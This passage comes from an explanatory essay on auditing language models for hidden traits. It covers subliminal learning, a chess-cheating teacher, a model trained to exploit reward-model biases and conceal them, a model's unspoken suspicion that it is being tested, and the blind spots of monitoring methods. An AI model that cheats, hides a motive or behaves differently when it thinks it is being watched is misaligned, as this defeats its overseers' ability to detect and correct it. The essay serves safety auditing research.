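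Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell number sequences written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

More complicated traits can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never on prompts with men's names or no names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before this training.

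They also tried to pass on something that has no name, a small network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. A student then trained on the teacher's unrelated text explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. When it learned from the written text alone, it explained none of the variance.

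It would be easy to conclude that models have dangerous features that people cannot name. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest a different explanation. They measured how a prompt about loving cats changes the teacher's activations:

**v** = average[**h**(*x*, cat prompt) − **h**(*x*, neutral prompt)]

where **h** is the activation and the average runs over many inputs *x*. Adding **v** to a model's activations has two kinds of effect. It makes the model talk about cats, and it also slightly changes unrelated output, such as which numbers the model writes, in ways that differ from model to model. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar direction, and that direction then makes it talk about cats as well. This would also explain why the trait usually fails to pass between different models, since the side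 effects are different.

On this account, the signal is hidden in the data. Someone reading the numbers would learn nothing about cats, but someone examining the direction inside the model might well label it "love of cats". Subliminal learning is therefore only indirect evidence about unnamed features. It shows that the cause of an important behaviour can be invisible to people who inspect one kind of evidence, but not that the model represents that cause in a way people can't describe. Researchers chose and deliberately taught even the random network, and they did not look for a feature that represented it.

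The effect also may not be robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that it disappeared under full training in three models. The effect depended on the prompt as well. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none.

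More direct evidence would come from ranking features by how much they change a dangerous behaviour, such as lying to a user, and then checking how many of the top features labelers can't describe. The closest result discussed so far is that Marks and colleagues could not interpret some influential features. But a feature that affects output doesn't necessarily affect safety, so this remains the least tested of the four conditions.

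### A missing concept with an ordinary name

Anthropic researchers planted a hidden motive in a language model and tested whether inspection could find it. During training, a separate system called a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to give high-scoring answers. Reward models have flaws, which a language model could learn to exploit.

The researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about such flaws using documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide doing so.

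*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a contest in which four teams investigated a model with this kind of motive without knowing what it was. Three found it using SAEs, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a similar task to an AI agent, which had to find the motive behind the model's habits and not just a habit such as putting chocolate in recipes. With an SAE, the agent reported features for single biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them, reward-model bias. Agents with an NLA, which describes whole activations in text, sometimes found descriptions that called a habit a known reward-model bias. According to Anthropic, these agents identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for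 agents without an NLA.

The SAE probably never formed a clear feature for reward-model bias, because it had learned from general text that did not include the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. The failure therefore came from a gap in the SAE's training data rather than from vocabulary bias, since "reward-model bias" was already a good name for the concept.

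The NLA also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. The researchers chose this setup because they would use it to audit a real model, but the experiment was therefore not a fair comparison of free text and a dictionary of features. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the concept behind them.

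The agents' expectations also led some of them to search in the wrong place, even though they had the right word available. Those that could search only the early training documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Those that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there.

NLAs have been more useful for finding a concept that researchers already had in mind. Anthropic wanted to know how often Claude suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, NLA descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. The researchers got these figures by instructing a grader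 to look for signs of this particular suspicion, so the same method would not have counted a state that nobody had thought to look for.

### Checks that need no names

A developer can see that a model cheats without knowing why. Behavioural tests put a model in various situations and record what it does, so they can detect the effects of a feature that nobody has named. But people still decide which situations to try and which behaviour counts as bad. Suppose testers sent 1,000 prompts to the student that sometimes answers in French, and only three contained a woman's name. With a 0.235 chance of a French answer to each of those three, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.235)³, or about 55%. If none of the prompts contained a woman's name, the testers would probably see no French answers. Claude's unspoken suspicions that it is being tested are a further problem, because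 a model that recognises a test might behave differently elsewhere.

Developers can also train a classifier on the model's activations to predict an outcome. For example, they might collect runs in which the model cheated and runs in which it didn't, and train the classifier to tell them apart. Nobody has to name the pattern it finds. The classifier also takes little compute to run, whereas an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for monitoring every step of a long training run. However, someone has to sort the runs first, and if they miss a subtle form of cheating, the classifier learns to treat it as honest work. A simple classifier can also miss a signal that another model picks up, as the failed attempt to identify the panda-lover's numbers shows.

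Interventions can test a cause without naming it. Blank and colleagues compared a student's activations before and after it learned a trait, and took the average difference as a direction, **u**, scaled here to length 1. They then let the trained student run, but reset its activation along that direction to the value in the original model:

**h**′ = **h** + [(**h**₀ − **h**) · **u**] **u**

where **h** is the trained student's activation and **h**₀ is the original model's. If **h** is (5, 2), **h**₀ is (1, 3) and **u** is (1, 0), the result is (1, 2), so only the first number changes. This removed more than half of the trait's effect. Nobody had to say what the direction meant, although the researchers did need to know which trait to measure.

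Ronge and colleagues found that the effect of changing a feature depended heavily on the layer, the context and the size of the change, and that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They argue that researchers should put less effort into making internal features understandable and more into reliably predicting and controlling what a model does. That priority seems sensible for safety, but internal evidence is still useful when a model may behave well only because its input looks like a test.

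A single direction may also capture only part of what a model has learned. Dubiński and colleagues searched for one direction that would make an untrained model imitate the random network. On inputs like those in training, the direction they found did as well as the student, explaining 39% of the variance. On unfamiliar inputs, it explained only 11%, compared with 29% for the student.

The same before-and-after comparison could help developers monitor training. They could save copies of a model at intervals, run the same prompts through each, and list the directions or SAE features that changed most, whether or not they had labels. They could then start by investigating the large changes they couldn't explain. It would be better to look at the largest shifts as well as the average over all prompts, because an average can hide changes that appear only in certain circumstances. If an activation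 shifts by 10 on 1% of prompts and stays the same on the rest, the average shift is only 0.1. An existing SAE might also lack a feature for something the model had just learned, as in the audit.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to make such comparisons throughout training. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the probability that a model would show a trait often rose sharply and then fell, which a test at the end could miss. Training on data from a teacher with no particular preference also shifted these probabilities, so developers would need a control run to know which changes were unusual.

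All these checks depend on human categories at some point. A before-and-after comparison can reveal a change that nobody has a word for, but a person still has to choose the prompts and decide whether the change is harmful. This is less of a weakness than it may seem, because people usually have words for the harms they want to prevent, such as fraud or sabotage, even when they have none for the internal cause. An unnamed feature is most dangerous when its harm is rare, delayed, or of a kind that nobody thought to test for.

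### What developers can do

Anyone who publishes a catalogue of features should state how much of the model it leaves unlabelled. This figure could be misleading if it only counts features. If 950 of 1,000 features have good labels, but the other 50 account for 40% of the total activity, the catalogue is 95% complete by count and 60% complete by activity. A third measure, the features' effect on the output, is probably the most relevant to safety. This figure should also cover features that researchers removed before labelling began, which made up more than half of the total in the Gemma dictionaries that Tian and colleagues studied.

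Labels also need testing on data that wasn't used to write them. Anthropic's bomb features and Karne's Serbian sentences both showed that a label can fit its original examples and then fail elsewhere. Behaviour also needs testing in more than one setting, because someone who tested the wolf-loving student without its usual instructions would have thought that little had changed. When researchers use a label to support a claim about safety, they should also check that it distinguishes the feature from its closest neighbours and predicts what happens when they change the feature's value.

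It makes sense for auditors to examine several layers, because the NLAs' descriptions in the 2026 experiment depended on the layer. Auditors who use an SAE should train it on the model's own training data if they can. In the earlier experiment that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on that data but failed with one whose training text left out the invented study. Combining inspection with behavioural tests and a search of the training data also helps auditors catch what any one method misses.

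Auditors should also report how often their methods find a problem that someone has planted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit detects such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden motive is still

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

With a detection rate of 75%, it would fall to 2.7%. These figures would be rough, because a real motive may be easier or harder to find than a planted one. But if a developer reports finding no hidden motive without giving a detection rate, outsiders have almost no way to judge how strong that evidence is.
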